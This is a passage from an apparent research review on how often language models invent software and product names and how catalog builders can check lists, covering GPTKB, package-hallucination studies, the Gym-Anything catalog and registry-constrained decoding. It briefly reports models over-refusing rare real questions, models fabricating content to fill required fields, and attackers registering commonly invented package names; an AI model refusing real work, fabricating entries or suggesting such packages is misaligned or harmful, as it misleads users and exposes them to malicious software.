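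All five models, which come from four companies, invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 different invented names but 42 percent of all invented mentions. Just over half of the 104 are one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name and that every company trains on much the same tutorials. If so, agreement between models is weak evidence that a product exists, even when the models come from different companies.

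These rates count every mention, including repeats. The share of inventions would be higher in a list without duplicates, as long as real names recur more often than invented ones. Haiku produced 1,098 mentions of 605 different invented names, and about 29,000 mentions of real packages. If the real mentions covered 5,000 different packages, which is only an assumption, a list without duplicates would contain 605 inventions among 5,605 names, or 11 percent, three times the rate per mention.

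### Collections of millions of names

Package studies cover only one kind of name and start from requests researchers wrote. Hu and colleagues instead let the model choose the subjects for GPTKB, the collection of GPT-4o-mini statements described earlier.

Hu and colleagues began with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for facts about him. The model then picked out the names in those facts, such as MIT, and they asked it about each one. After ten rounds, they had asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million. Names for which the model returned nothing dropped out, so the collection was roughly filtered before anyone checked it.

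In the existence check, another model, Llama-3.1-70B, had to decide whether the five search results supported a thing's existence, without drawing on its own memory.

Some invented names came from continuing a series. GPT-4o-mini produced fictional characters named "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and kept attaching wrong numbers to real names, as in "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Software makers number their products too, so a model could easily list a version that was never released.

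The team has since built two more collections from newer models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, built from GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes version 2.0, built from GPT-5.1. For version 2.0, both people and a model judged samples of the names.

| | First version | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
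|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the names | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Named things | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Verifiable | 74% | 85.3% | 96% (people), 92.3% (model) |
| Plausible | 9% | 3.4% | 2% (people), 6.7% (model) |
| Unverifiable | 17% | 11.3% | 2% (people), 1% (model) |

Newer models may invent far fewer names, but we can't tell from the figures how many fewer, because several other things changed along with the model.

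The share of names that can be verified depends partly on how far a collection extends into obscure subjects. In the first version, 80 percent of names from the first five rounds were verifiable, compared with 74 percent over all ten. For a fairer comparison of models, Hu and colleagues drew about 20,000 names from each of three. The verifiable share was 80 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 95 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and 98 percent for GPT-4o. A model from 2024 therefore scored higher on a small collection than GPT-5.1 did on a much larger one in 2026, which suggests that the size of the model and the scope of the collection can matter as much as the year.

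In the first version, the researchers searched for only the bare name, but in version 2.0 the judges also saw a one-sentence description, which makes the right pages easier to find. However, a model wrote that description, and a convincing one could also sway the judge. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) measured the effect of descriptions on individual facts. The model judge rated 92.8 percent of the facts true when it had a description of the subject and 80.0 percent when it did not.

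The choice of judge also affects the results, particularly the share of negative verdicts. Hu and colleagues compared three model judges on facts without descriptions. Llama-4-Scout, which used fixed search queries, labeled 19.9 percent of the facts false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labeled 1.7 and 1.4 percent false. These tests checked facts rather than whether things exist, but a similar effect could explain much of the fall in unverifiable names from 17 percent to 1 or 2 percent.

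Version 2.0 also merges different names for the same thing, which reduced 2.3 million labels to 1.6 million things. Earlier versions could count the Elbe several times, as "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and so on. Merging probably lowers the verifiable share, because well-known real things tend to have the most names. This change would therefore make the improvement look smaller than it is.

The 96 percent figure comes from only 200 names. Chance alone could easily move such a result between about 92 and 98 percent, so the figure is compatible with the model judge's 92.3 percent.

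A name that can't be verified may still be real. In version 2.0, the human judge could not verify "God and Fatherland", described as the English form of the Colombian Air Force's motto. The motto may well exist in Spanish, with no English page that gives this translation. The judge rated "John Martin", supposedly a South Carolina statesman of the Revolutionary era, only plausible. A name that common would be hard to confirm even if he was real. Small software products with ordinary names are hard to confirm for the same reason.

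The figures for obscure things may be the most useful ones for catalogs. Of the things in version 2.0 that are missing from the public database Wikidata, 90.5 percent were verifiable, 4.9 percent plausible and 4.6 percent unverifiable. Niche business software is often missing from Wikidata too, so a strong model's list of such products might contain doubtful names at twice the overall rate.

But GPTKB contains little software. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) classified a random sample of 1,000 entities from version 1.5. They put 60.0 percent under the humanities, 23.8 percent under the arts, 7.0 percent under business and 4.0 percent under technology. GPTKB's names also arose differently from those in a catalog. A program enters GPTKB because the model mentioned it in a fact about something else, perhaps its maker. The model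 wasn't asked for twelve programs of one kind, so it had no list to fill.

### Engineering tools outside an inventory

*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) comes closest to a study of a product catalog. It concerns Online-CADCOM, a research website that recommends engineering software. The site's developers maintain an inventory of 82 tools they have verified. The researchers sent 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking them to recommend tools in four areas of engineering, including circuit board design. They tested two generations of models, with and without extended reasoning.

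When the models could answer freely, 59 to 74 percent of the tools they named were not in the inventory of 82 tools. The paper calls this the hallucination rate, but the rate includes real software. Altium Designer and LTspice, both well-known programs for electronics engineers, count as hallucinations because they are not in the inventory.

One of the researchers searched the web for the 197 most frequent names that did not match the inventory and found that none was an invented product. These names accounted for 15,634 of the 20,430 unmatched mentions, or 76.5 percent. Of the classified mentions, 59.3 percent referred to real products that the inventory lacked, 22.6 percent were inexact references to tools in the inventory, and 18.0 percent were labels such as "Practical Tips" rather than product names.

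This is good evidence that the engineering tools these models name most often are real. It is much weaker evidence about the rarer names, which make up the remaining 23.5 percent of outside mentions and were not classified. In the package study of 2024, most invented names came from only one model, so any inventions here are probably among the rare names. The invented share of outside mentions could be anywhere from zero to 23.5 percent.

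The researchers' method of collecting names also favored real products. In free text, their program identified an outside tool by a typical word such as "Designer" or "Studio", a version number, or its presence on a list of known commercial products. It could therefore miss an invented tool with an unusual name but would catch a famous real one. In a check of 50 answers, the program missed 28 tool names, 27 of them in free text.

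Catalog builders often want a model to fill in fixed fields, such as name, maker and features, so that a program can read the result. When the researchers required such a format without supplying any real names, the share of outside names rose from 65.3 to 75.4 percent in the older generation of models and from 66.7 to 81.8 percent in the newer one. They suggest that a required name field leads a model to enter something even when it has no good candidate.

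This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it by allowing empty fields. Part of the rise may also come from their program, which finds names more reliably in labeled fields than in free text. And an outside name is usually a real product, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the model invented more products. Letting the model leave a row empty would still be sensible for a catalog builder.

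The researchers also gave the models the full inventory of permitted tools, with an instruction to recommend nothing else and a fixed format for the answer. The share of names not in the inventory then fell to between 3.3 and 14.9 percent, depending on the model.

### What the rates suggest for commercial products

The share of invented products in a catalog probably depends heavily on how well known the products are. The audit of frequent engineering tools suggests it may be close to zero for the leading tools in a large field. For niche products, the figures for things missing from Wikidata are a better guide. Of those things, 4.6 percent were unverifiable and another 4.9 percent only plausible, although some of these surely exist.

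The package rates of 3.6 to 5.0 percent fall between these levels, but there are reasons to think they understate the rate for a catalog. They count mentions rather than different names, and they come from code, where a model can stay with packages it knows well. PyPI and npm also hold about five million names between them, so an invented name may match a real package by chance and count as correct. There are far fewer commercial product names, so an invented one is less likely to match a real product.

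Other differences make invented names less likely among commercial products. Their makers advertise them, and asking for widely used products, as Aggarwal and colleagues did for *Gym-Anything*, steers the model toward names that were common in its training data. Asking this way helps less in narrow categories, which have few widely used products.

If a recent, capable model is asked for widely used products, it seems reasonable to guess that 2 to 10 percent of the names will be invented. The lower end corresponds to the share of unverifiable names in GPTKB 2.0, and the upper end to the share of all doubtful names among things missing from Wikidata. In a list of 16,600 products, the size of the *Gym-Anything* catalog, about 330 to 1,660 would be invented. The range is wide because none of the studies behind it measured commercial products.

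Anyone with a catalog can get a better estimate by checking a random sample by hand. If 9 of 300 entries were invented, the estimate would be 3 percent, with a margin from about 1.6 to 5.6 percent. A separate sample from the narrowest categories would also be useful, since the rate there could be much higher than the average.

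## Why a model cannot reliably check its own list

The simplest way to clean a list is to ask the model that wrote it which products are real. In a *closed-book check* like this, a model judges each entry from memory alone. Three claims support using an outside source instead. A model that lacked the facts when it wrote the list still lacks them when it checks. A product that the model invents every time looks like one it knows. And if the wording of a question implies that a product exists, the model is likely to assume that it does. Each claim is partly true, but closed-book checks work better than the three together suggest.

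### Missing facts stay missing

Asking a model to check its list gives it no new facts about radiology viewers, but it may still know enough to reject its own inventions, because judging a name can be easier than producing one. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested this on academic references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). They asked six models to list five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles, and the other models invented more.

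Each model then judged its own titles by answering two kinds of question. The direct question was whether the work existed, and the model answered it ten times in each of three wordings. The indirect question was who wrote the work. The model answered it in three separate sessions and then compared the three answers. This method comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and see whether the details match.

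For GPT-4, the indirect question reached an AUC of 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining the two kinds of question worked better than using either alone. So GPT-4 could often have rejected a title it had just made up. The three models that invented the most titles were poor at detecting them.

A catalog builder could ask a model several times who makes VoxelLume Viewer and see whether the answers agree. This check would probably fail when the name suggests an answer. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it was asked who wrote it, it named the people who wrote a real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Similarly, a model would probably name Adobe as the maker of any invented product whose name starts with "Adobe". The check can also wrongly flag a real work as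 invented when the model cannot recall who wrote it. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model correct whole answers. The model wrote a draft, wrote questions to test it, answered them and then wrote a final version. They tried this with Llama 65B, an early model from Meta, on 56 questions such as which politicians were born in Boston.

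The share of names that were correct rose from 17 to 36 percent. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. On harder lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, the share rose from 12 to 22 percent with almost no loss of correct names.

The gain came from asking about one name at a time. Only about 17 percent of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70 percent of the separate checking questions correctly. Hiding the draft also helped. When the model wrote and answered its questions in one pass, with the draft in its context, the share of politicians who were correct reached only 29 percent, because models tend to repeat text that is already there. On the harder lists, open questions did slightly better than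 yes-or-no questions, with 22 percent of names correct compared with 19 percent.

These results carry over only partly to invented products. A wrong name on such a list may belong to a real person, such as Hillary Clinton on a list of politicians born in New York. A model can correct that error if it can recall that she was born in Chicago. The equivalent error in a software catalog is listing Photoshop under spreadsheets. An invented product has no such fact to recall, so the model has to detect that it has no information about the product.

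*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) compared four language models. Google's FLAN-T5 wrote the fewest true sentences but was generally the best at judging other statements when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Without those passages, its accuracy fell from 93.8 to 74.4 percent on one set of claims and from 85.5 to 56.0 percent on another, where calling every claim true would have scored 70.6 percent. Much of its accuracy therefore depended on reading evidence, which a model does not have when it checks a list from memory.

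### Inventions that come back every time

Checking by repetition, or *self-consistency*, assumes that a model that is guessing will give a different answer each time. But Spracklen and colleagues often got the same invented package name every time they repeated a request.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same science or trivia question again. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 randomly drawn ones all meant the same thing. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Asking the same question repeatedly may therefore expose a smaller share of errors as models grow.

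A detector based on how much the answers varied had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. This drop partly follows from the definition, since the researchers selected the self-consistent errors because the answers agreed. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a more informative result, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Detectors that read a model's internal activity also lost accuracy, though less than the detector based on variation.

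Using a different model as the checker may help. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This may work less well for package names, because the five models in Churilov's tests often invented the same ones. A second model would probably catch many product names that the first one pieced together by chance, but fewer that both picked up from the same misleading text.

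### Questions that take the product for granted

The third claim is about how the question is worded. "What does VoxelLume Viewer cost?" presupposes that the product exists, unlike "Does VoxelLume Viewer exist?" Jung and Gonen compared these two kinds of question using the non-existent names described earlier.

The set has 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works. Each technical term is a real one with half its words replaced, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry".

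Researchers asked models whether each named thing existed, what it was, and when and where it arose or took place. Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and its judgments agreed well with four people's on a sample of 120 replies. Six small, openly available models accepted 16.2 percent of the names when asked whether the things existed, and 33.4 percent when asked what they were. Across all four kinds of question, the acceptance rate ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

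The table shows how often selected models accepted non-existent things in smaller samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
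| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |

The newer Gemini model did no better than its predecessor on most of these questions. Larger models were not reliably better either. In the Qwen 3 family, models improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version accepted more non-existent things as real than the 14-billion one.

The *catch rate* of a check is the share of hallucinated entries it removes. If Gemini 3.6 Flash were asked directly, in a closed-book check, whether each thing existed, its catch rate on these samples would be 91 to 94 percent. That is far higher than the argument from missing facts implies.

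A model would probably be worse at spotting its own invented products than the researchers' invented ones, because it writes names to which it assigns a high probability. In tests of seven open models, Jung and Gonen found that more probable names were somewhat more likely to pass as real, although the correlation was weak (0.19). They did not test this directly by having a current model check a list it had written itself.

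A high catch rate also doesn't measure how many real entries a check removes. Across eight models, those that more often declined to answer questions about non-existent things also tended to decline more questions about rare real things, with a correlation of 0.78 over all the kinds of question. For common real things, the correlation was only 0.31. A model that rejects invented viewers may therefore reject obscure real ones too. When Bang and colleagues asked short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B, the most careful of the six small models, declined 83 percent of them, while GPT-4o declined only 4 percent. Some of Llama's success with non-existent names may come from declining too readily.

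Even a correct rejection can introduce a new error. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which a model had declined to treat a name as real, and found that 17 percent contained false or invented details about related things. If a model rejects a product and suggests another the user may have meant, the suggestion needs checking as well.

Models often fail to notice that a software package is invented when a request assumes it exists. *Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models with requests to use things that do not exist. The models went along with 94 percent of the requests for invented JavaScript packages and 63 percent of those for invented Python packages. For the five largest models, the figures were still 87 and 50 percent. But the 17 models correctly handled 86 percent of misspelled names of real packages, perhaps because a misspelling resembles a name they know.

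Across all the impossible requests, including those for algorithms that cannot work, models also complied more often when the request was worded as routine documentation work (64 percent) than when it was worded as a question from a curious person or a learner (about 43 percent). Each task appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. In 19 percent of the failures, the model expressed doubt and then wrote the code anyway. A program that looks only for a package name in the answer would miss that doubt.

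The only demonstration with invented application software is much smaller. Su (2025), in *Method-Based Reasoning for Large Language Models*, made up two programs, SuHongKey and HongHanKey, and asked GPT-4o about them. When asked how to create a project in SuHongKey, the model typically replied that it could find no documentation for such software. When Su first mentioned creating one project and then another, and asked how to "re-create" a project, the model tended to give detailed instructions for the non-existent program.

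Both requests assume SuHongKey exists, so that assumption alone cannot explain the change. The extra mention of projects may have drawn attention away from the name. Su then had the system store an instruction to check first whether the software exists. Over 20 runs, the average similarity between the model's replies and a sentence about checking that SuHongKey is real rose from 0.47 to 0.78.

That score measures how close two texts are in meaning, so a reply could score higher by repeating the instruction, even if the model did not reject the program. Su does not report how often each wording produced a refusal, and the refusal does not show whether the chatbot had searched the web. With only two names, the demonstration shows that changing the wording can matter, but not how often it does or whether a name like VoxelLume Viewer would have the same effect.

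The answer format can have a similar effect. One test in *PhantomFill* (2026) gave models engagement counts but not the text of any replies. GPT-5.5 made up content in 1 of 40 trials when it could answer in free text, in none when a structured format let it leave the information out, and in all of them when the fields were required. Ten of the 13 models invented content in every trial with required fields, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill them in. The test did not involve products, but a check that requires a maker and a release date for every entry could easily produce the same behavior, so it should let the model answer "unknown".

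### Which entries to search first

Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots that search the web before answering often decline to describe things that don't exist, probably because the search returns nothing. They did not measure how often this happens. They also note that a search for a rare term may return a few matches and the chatbot may still invent an answer, that search may help less in languages other than English, and that privacy concerns prevent searching in some settings.

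Where search is possible, a closed-book check can help decide which entries to look up first. Suppose 5 percent of a list is invented, and the model's doubts separate real entries from invented ones as well as GPT-4's did for its references, with an AUC of 0.88. If the scores for real and invented entries follow bell curves of equal width, the most doubtful 30 percent of the list would contain about 85 percent of the inventions. The other 70 percent of the list would include inventions that the model repeats with confidence, so a sample of the entries it was sure about also needs checking.

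This ordering saves little if a program does the searching. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues paid about $74 to have GPT-4 judge 1,000 titles using all their questions, and $75 for 3,000 web searches. At that price, one search for each of the 16,600 products in a catalog the size of *Gym-Anything*'s would cost about $415. Models have become much cheaper since then, but a catalog builder who can afford to search for every entry has little reason to skip any. The ordering is more useful to a person who has to visit makers' websites or call them and may have time for only a few hundred products.

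A model checking its own list should be given one name at a time, without the rest of the list, and asked both whether the product exists and who makes it. A negative answer is a reason to search for the product rather than delete it, because the product may be real but obscure or newer than the model's training data.

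## How a search-grounded existence check works

In a *search-grounded check*, a model judges each entry using web pages instead of its memory. Aggarwal and colleagues ran one on every product in the catalog they built for *Gym-Anything*. They describe the check in only two sentences but explain the steps around it in detail, so readers can see what depended on it.

### From 894 occupations to 200 installed products

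The researchers started with 894 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. They gave these to GPT-5 in batches of ten and asked which categories of software each occupation uses. The model had no fixed set of categories to choose from, so it could name the same category in several ways. To merge the variants, the researchers grouped names that were at least 92 percent alike in spelling, ignoring word order, and used a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, to decide unclear cases.

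GPT-5 then listed widely used products in each category, along with their operating systems and alternative names. Aggarwal and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the model had access to web search at this stage, but their appendix does not mention it. If the model did search, its list probably contained fewer invented products than one written from memory, and the earlier estimate of 2 to 10 percent would be too high for this catalog.

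After merging duplicates, they removed products filed under the wrong category and ran the existence check. Other models then labeled each product's price and type of interface, and Gemini 3 Pro used Google Search to judge whether an outsider could run the product. This access test considered each product's most permissive version. For example, NinjaTrader, a financial trading program, would pass if its free simulation mode worked without a login.

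| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Occupations | 894 |
| Pairs of an occupation and a category it uses | 5,584 |
| Categories after merging | about 1,400 |
| Products after enumeration and merging | about 16,000 |
| Products in the access test | about 16,600 |
| Products that passed the access test | 8,013 |
| Products that passed all filters | about 3,400 |
| Products selected | about 488 |
| Products installed as environments | 200 |

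To pass all the filters, a product also had to be free, have a graphical interface, run on Windows, Linux or Android, and let users install it themselves. The researchers selected products in several rounds, starting with those linked to the most economic output and then adding others to cover fields such as healthcare and engineering and all 22 major occupation groups. They had the computing budget to build 200. A bug in the selection code let in 53 of the 200, although all 53 were also in the larger selection.

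### What an invented product would distort

Aggarwal and colleagues estimated each occupation's economic output from its number of workers and average wage, scaled so that all occupations together add up to US GDP. They then assigned part of that output to each product:

product's output = sum over occupations of (occupation's output × share of work done on computers × category's share of that work × product's share of the category)

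Suppose an occupation produces $10 billion a year, half of its work involves computers, and radiology viewers account for 10 percent of that half. The category then receives $500 million. If a model gives the invented VoxelLume Viewer 4 percent of the category, it receives $20 million and the real viewers share $480 million. The total for radiology viewers doesn't change, so the error affects the ranking of products within the category but not the category's importance.

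An invented product could also influence the final selection without appearing in it. When a high-ranking product could not be installed freely, a model chose the closest usable alternative from the same category, which took the original's place in the ranking. Aggarwal and colleagues made about 429 such substitutions. One example they give is the Bloomberg Terminal, a paid financial data service with an estimated $79.5 billion of output. If the invented VoxelLume Viewer had passed the existence check and a model had then classed it as restricted to hospitals, a real viewer could have entered the selection in its place.

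The errors probably have little effect on the 200 products. The model that estimated the shares had web access and would probably give little weight to a product it could find nothing about. The researchers also present their figures as a reasonable ranking rather than precise amounts, and ask others not to cite the ranking. The errors would matter more to someone using the catalog as a plain list of software, where an invented product counts as much as Excel.

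### The missing numbers

Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how many products the existence check removed, its catch rate, or its *wrong-removal rate* (the share of real entries that a check removes by mistake).

The paper's other counts don't supply the missing number. It gives about 16,000 products after enumeration, but the access test, run after cleaning, covered 16,604 (8,013 passed and 8,591 failed). Removing products can't make a list longer, so the two counts must differ in rounding or in what they include. The body of the paper gives a different count for the catalog before cleaning, about 16,600.

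To measure how often the check removed real products and how often it kept invented ones, someone would have to verify a sample of the removed products and a sample of the kept ones by hand. Even an exact count of removals would not be enough, because it would mix invented products with real ones that are obscure or discontinued, and it would leave out the invented ones that the check missed.

The paper also leaves out the instructions for the check, whether the model judged one product at a time, and what happened when it was unsure. Aggarwal and colleagues name the models for most stages, but not for this one. The checking model was probably a version of Gemini, since they used Gemini with Google Search for the access test. If so, one company's model wrote the list and another's checked it, which may have helped. When they compared ways of auditing their installed environments, a different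 model found on average 2.1 more problems per environment than the model that had done the installing.

In the access test, a model with web search looked again at every remaining product, but the test does not seem to have had a category for products that don't exist. All 8,591 failures fall under one of three reasons: the product needs an organization's account, a free personal account or special hardware. An invented product that reached this test would have had to be counted as either usable or restricted.

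The answer may be in the model replies from the cleaning stage, all of which Aggarwal and colleagues saved so that others could reproduce the work. Those replies would show which products the check removed. In the summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, the researchers write that they release all code, infrastructure and benchmark data. However, Gym Anything's *Introduction* to the released software lists only the core program, the test environments and the agents as its main parts, and its *Extras* page describes additional research tools for building environments and generating tasks. Neither page mentions the product catalog or the existence check.

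### Installation as stronger proof

Installing and running a product is better evidence that it exists than a search, because an invented product can appear on a web page but nobody can run it. Aggarwal and colleagues have this evidence for the 200 products they built environments for. Gym Anything's *creation_audit* page describes how an agent receives a product's name, such as Moodle, a platform for online courses, then writes installation scripts, starts the program and collects screenshots and logs. A separate agent reviews this evidence, partly to confirm that the right software is open. The researchers also checked by hand that every environment launched.

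This method is too slow and too limited for a whole catalog. Each environment takes 30 minutes to several hours, so 16,600 products would need at least 8,300 hours of computer time. It also leaves out the products that failed the access test, which make up more than half of the catalog.

The 200 successes do not show that the rest of the catalog is real, because the researchers chose products that were free, installable, and either widely used or important to a particular field. Such products appear often in a model's training text, so the model was unlikely to have invented them.

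### Six steps from a name to a decision

A search-grounded check has six steps, although a single request to a model may combine several of them:

1. Write a search query from the entry's name and perhaps its category or maker.
2. Retrieve web pages.
3. Match the name, separating pages about the intended product from pages about other things with similar names.
4. Judge whether the matching pages support the product's existence.
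5. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or unresolved, with the pages behind it.
6. Apply a rule that turns the verdict into an action, such as keeping or removing the entry.

Three entries from a list of radiology viewers show what can go wrong. RadiAnt DICOM Viewer is real and VoxelLume Viewer is invented. The third, "Slicer", is ambiguous. It probably means 3D Slicer, a real medical imaging program, but "slicer" can also mean a program that prepares objects for 3D printing, a filter in Excel or a kitchen tool. The search results described below are illustrations, not records of actual searches.

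The full name is enough to find RadiAnt DICOM Viewer, but a search for "Slicer" alone might return only pages about 3D printing, so adding "radiology viewer" would help. However, a model wrote the catalog's attributes and may have got them wrong. If it had listed RadiAnt under the wrong maker, a query that included the maker could miss the product's website. It is therefore safer to search once for the exact name and once for the name with its category. Searching for alternative names helps to find renamed products, though the model may have invented some of those names too.

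The search can miss a real product if the product is new, has a website only in Korean, or appears mainly in documents behind a login. Location can also matter. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* documentation describes how developers can tailor results to a user's latitude and longitude, and a product sold only in Japan might be easier to find with a Japanese location. If the search misses a product, later steps can't correct the error, because the judge can only assess the pages it receives.

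A search for VoxelLume Viewer would probably return some results, because search engines often return pages that match only part of a query. The results might include other viewers with "Voxel" in their names. The matching step has to reject these, but a model that matches names too loosely might accept one as a variant spelling. For "Slicer", the model could also make the opposite mistake and remove a real product if the search returned only pages about 3D printing. Those pages show that some software is called a slicer, but not that the catalog's entry is real. If the model accepted one as proof, it would keep the right entry for the wrong reason and might copy the wrong maker into the catalog.

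A page that contains a product's exact name may still be poor evidence that the product exists. Suppose an article on the 20 best radiology viewers lists VoxelLume Viewer without a link, a screenshot or a maker. Its writer may have copied the name from a chatbot. A download page, a manual or a review by someone who has used the program is much stronger evidence. The judging model may also rely on its training data instead of the retrieved pages. One safeguard is to require the model to quote the sentence that names the product and have an ordinary program confirm that the sentence is on the page.

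RadiAnt would get the verdict "supported", based on the pages about it. VoxelLume Viewer should get "unresolved", because an empty search does not prove that the product doesn't exist. "Contradicted" suits entries that conflict with a page, such as a maker's announcement that it no longer offers the product. "Slicer" should count as supported under its full name, 3D Slicer.

Aggarwal and colleagues used a similar three-way verdict in another part of their project. To grade agents' work, they needed facts about the datasets in their tasks, such as the correct location of a tumor in a scan. A model listed the claims to check and suggested a search query for each. A model with Google Search then labeled each claim verified, contradicted or unverified, and gave its source, its confidence and an explanation. They instructed it to search extensively and not to settle for "unverified".

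That instruction makes sense for datasets, where each claim has a correct value that somebody may have published. It would be risky in an existence check, because an invented product has no page to find. A model pushed to resolve every case might accept a product with a similar name as a match.

The check needs a rule for unresolved entries. For the dataset facts, Aggarwal and colleagues dropped everything unverified because they considered no information much better than false information. In a catalog, the same rule would remove VoxelLume Viewer, along with every real product that the search failed to find. Removing only contradicted entries would keep both those real products and VoxelLume Viewer. A third option is to repeat the search with different queries and send whatever remains unresolved to a person.

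The rule also needs options besides keeping or removing an entry. "Slicer" should stay under a corrected name, and it may be better to label a discontinued product than to delete it.

### What Google's search tool returns

With Google's search tool, most of the check takes place within one request. In Google's sample code, the developer sends the model a question and lists Google Search as a tool it may use. The model can then write its own queries, read the results and answer.

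The tool also returns a record of the search. In Google's example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and the record contains the search queries, such as "who won euro 2024", and links to two sources, Al Jazeera and UEFA. The record also shows which sources support each part of the answer. Al Jazeera alone supports the first sentence, and both sources support the second.

The queries show whether the model searched for the full product name, and the links show where its evidence came from. But in Google's example, each source entry contains only a link and the site's name, so someone who wants to know whether a page mentions VoxelLume Viewer has to open it. The record is also less useful for negative answers, because there is usually no page to cite for the claim that a product does not exist.

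Turning on the tool does not guarantee a search. According to a 2024 version of Google's documentation, developers could set a threshold that controlled when the tool searched. Newer models determine this themselves, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *How to tell if a web search actually happened*. In another forum post, *Issue with Web Search Grounding in Gemini 2.5 Flash*, a developer reports that a model ran no searches even when explicitly instructed to. This is a single complaint about an older model, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

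If the model does not search, the check becomes a closed-book check, based only on the model's memory, without anyone noticing. If the choice to search also depends on that memory, the model might skip names that look familiar, including invented names it produces every time, and these may be the names that most need a search.

A catalog builder can detect this with a program that checks each reply's record for search queries. Google Cloud defines the search-query field as optional and fills it in only when the evidence comes from Google Search. If the field is empty, the builder should treat the verdict as unsupported and repeat the request. Links in the answer are not enough to show that a search took place, because a model can make up links as well as product names.

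A more dependable method is to run the search separately and give the results to the model, as Hu and colleagues did for GPTKB. Every entry then gets a search, and the builder can save the results and give them to a second model. But the model cannot try another query when the results are poor, unless the builder adds a step for that.

### Looking up names in a registry

A registry lookup needs no search query and no judgment about evidence. Everyone who uses the same copy of the registry gets the same answer, and each lookup takes a fraction of a second.

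*PackMonitor* applies such a list while the model is writing, so that the model cannot produce an unregistered package name in an installation command. Suppose the list contains only pandas, pillow and pydicom, and the model has written "py". The most probable next token might be "viewer", but no name on the list starts with "pyviewer", so the program blocks that token. It allows "dicom", which completes a real name. It also prevents the model from ending the name with a space or line break until the name matches one on the list.

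The real list is much longer, since PyPI alone has more than 700,000 packages. To avoid searching the whole list at every step, the program converts it once, in advance, into a deterministic finite automaton. This works like a map of all valid spellings, in which each position shows which characters may follow. The program stores the map and loads it when the model runs.

The restriction applies only to installation commands, because applying it everywhere would prevent the model from writing normal sentences and code. In tests on five models, the share of hallucinated packages fell to zero in every setting, including for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where it had been 11.6 percent. The method added only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and did not lower the models' scores on a standard programming test.

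This result is impressive but partly true by design, because the list that restricts the model also defines which packages are real. *PackMonitor* guarantees that a package name is registered, but the package may not do what the user needs. For example, when a user wants to install Protocol Buffers, a Google tool for exchanging data, a model may suggest google-protobuf. That name resembles google.protobuf, which programmers write in their code, but it is not on the list. *PackMonitor* blocks it, but the model could still choose a registered package unrelated to the request. The list also doesn't protect users if an attacker has registered a name that models tend to invent.

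The method needs a finite list of valid names that a program can read in full. Package registries provide one. The standard Python installer normally looks up package names in PyPI, so developers have to register a package there if they want others to install it this way. This keeps the list complete without anyone having to search for missing packages.

Commercial software has no such central point. A company can sell a program on its own website, through sales staff or as part of a larger suite, or write it for a single client. The company doesn't need an authority to approve the name, and it doesn't have to report when it renames or withdraws the product.

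App stores list only the apps they distribute, trademark offices only the names that companies have chosen to protect, and review sites only the products that somebody has submitted. A trademark may also belong to a product that never reached the market. Treating any of these lists as complete would repeat the mistake of the engineering-tools study, which counted real programs as hallucinations.

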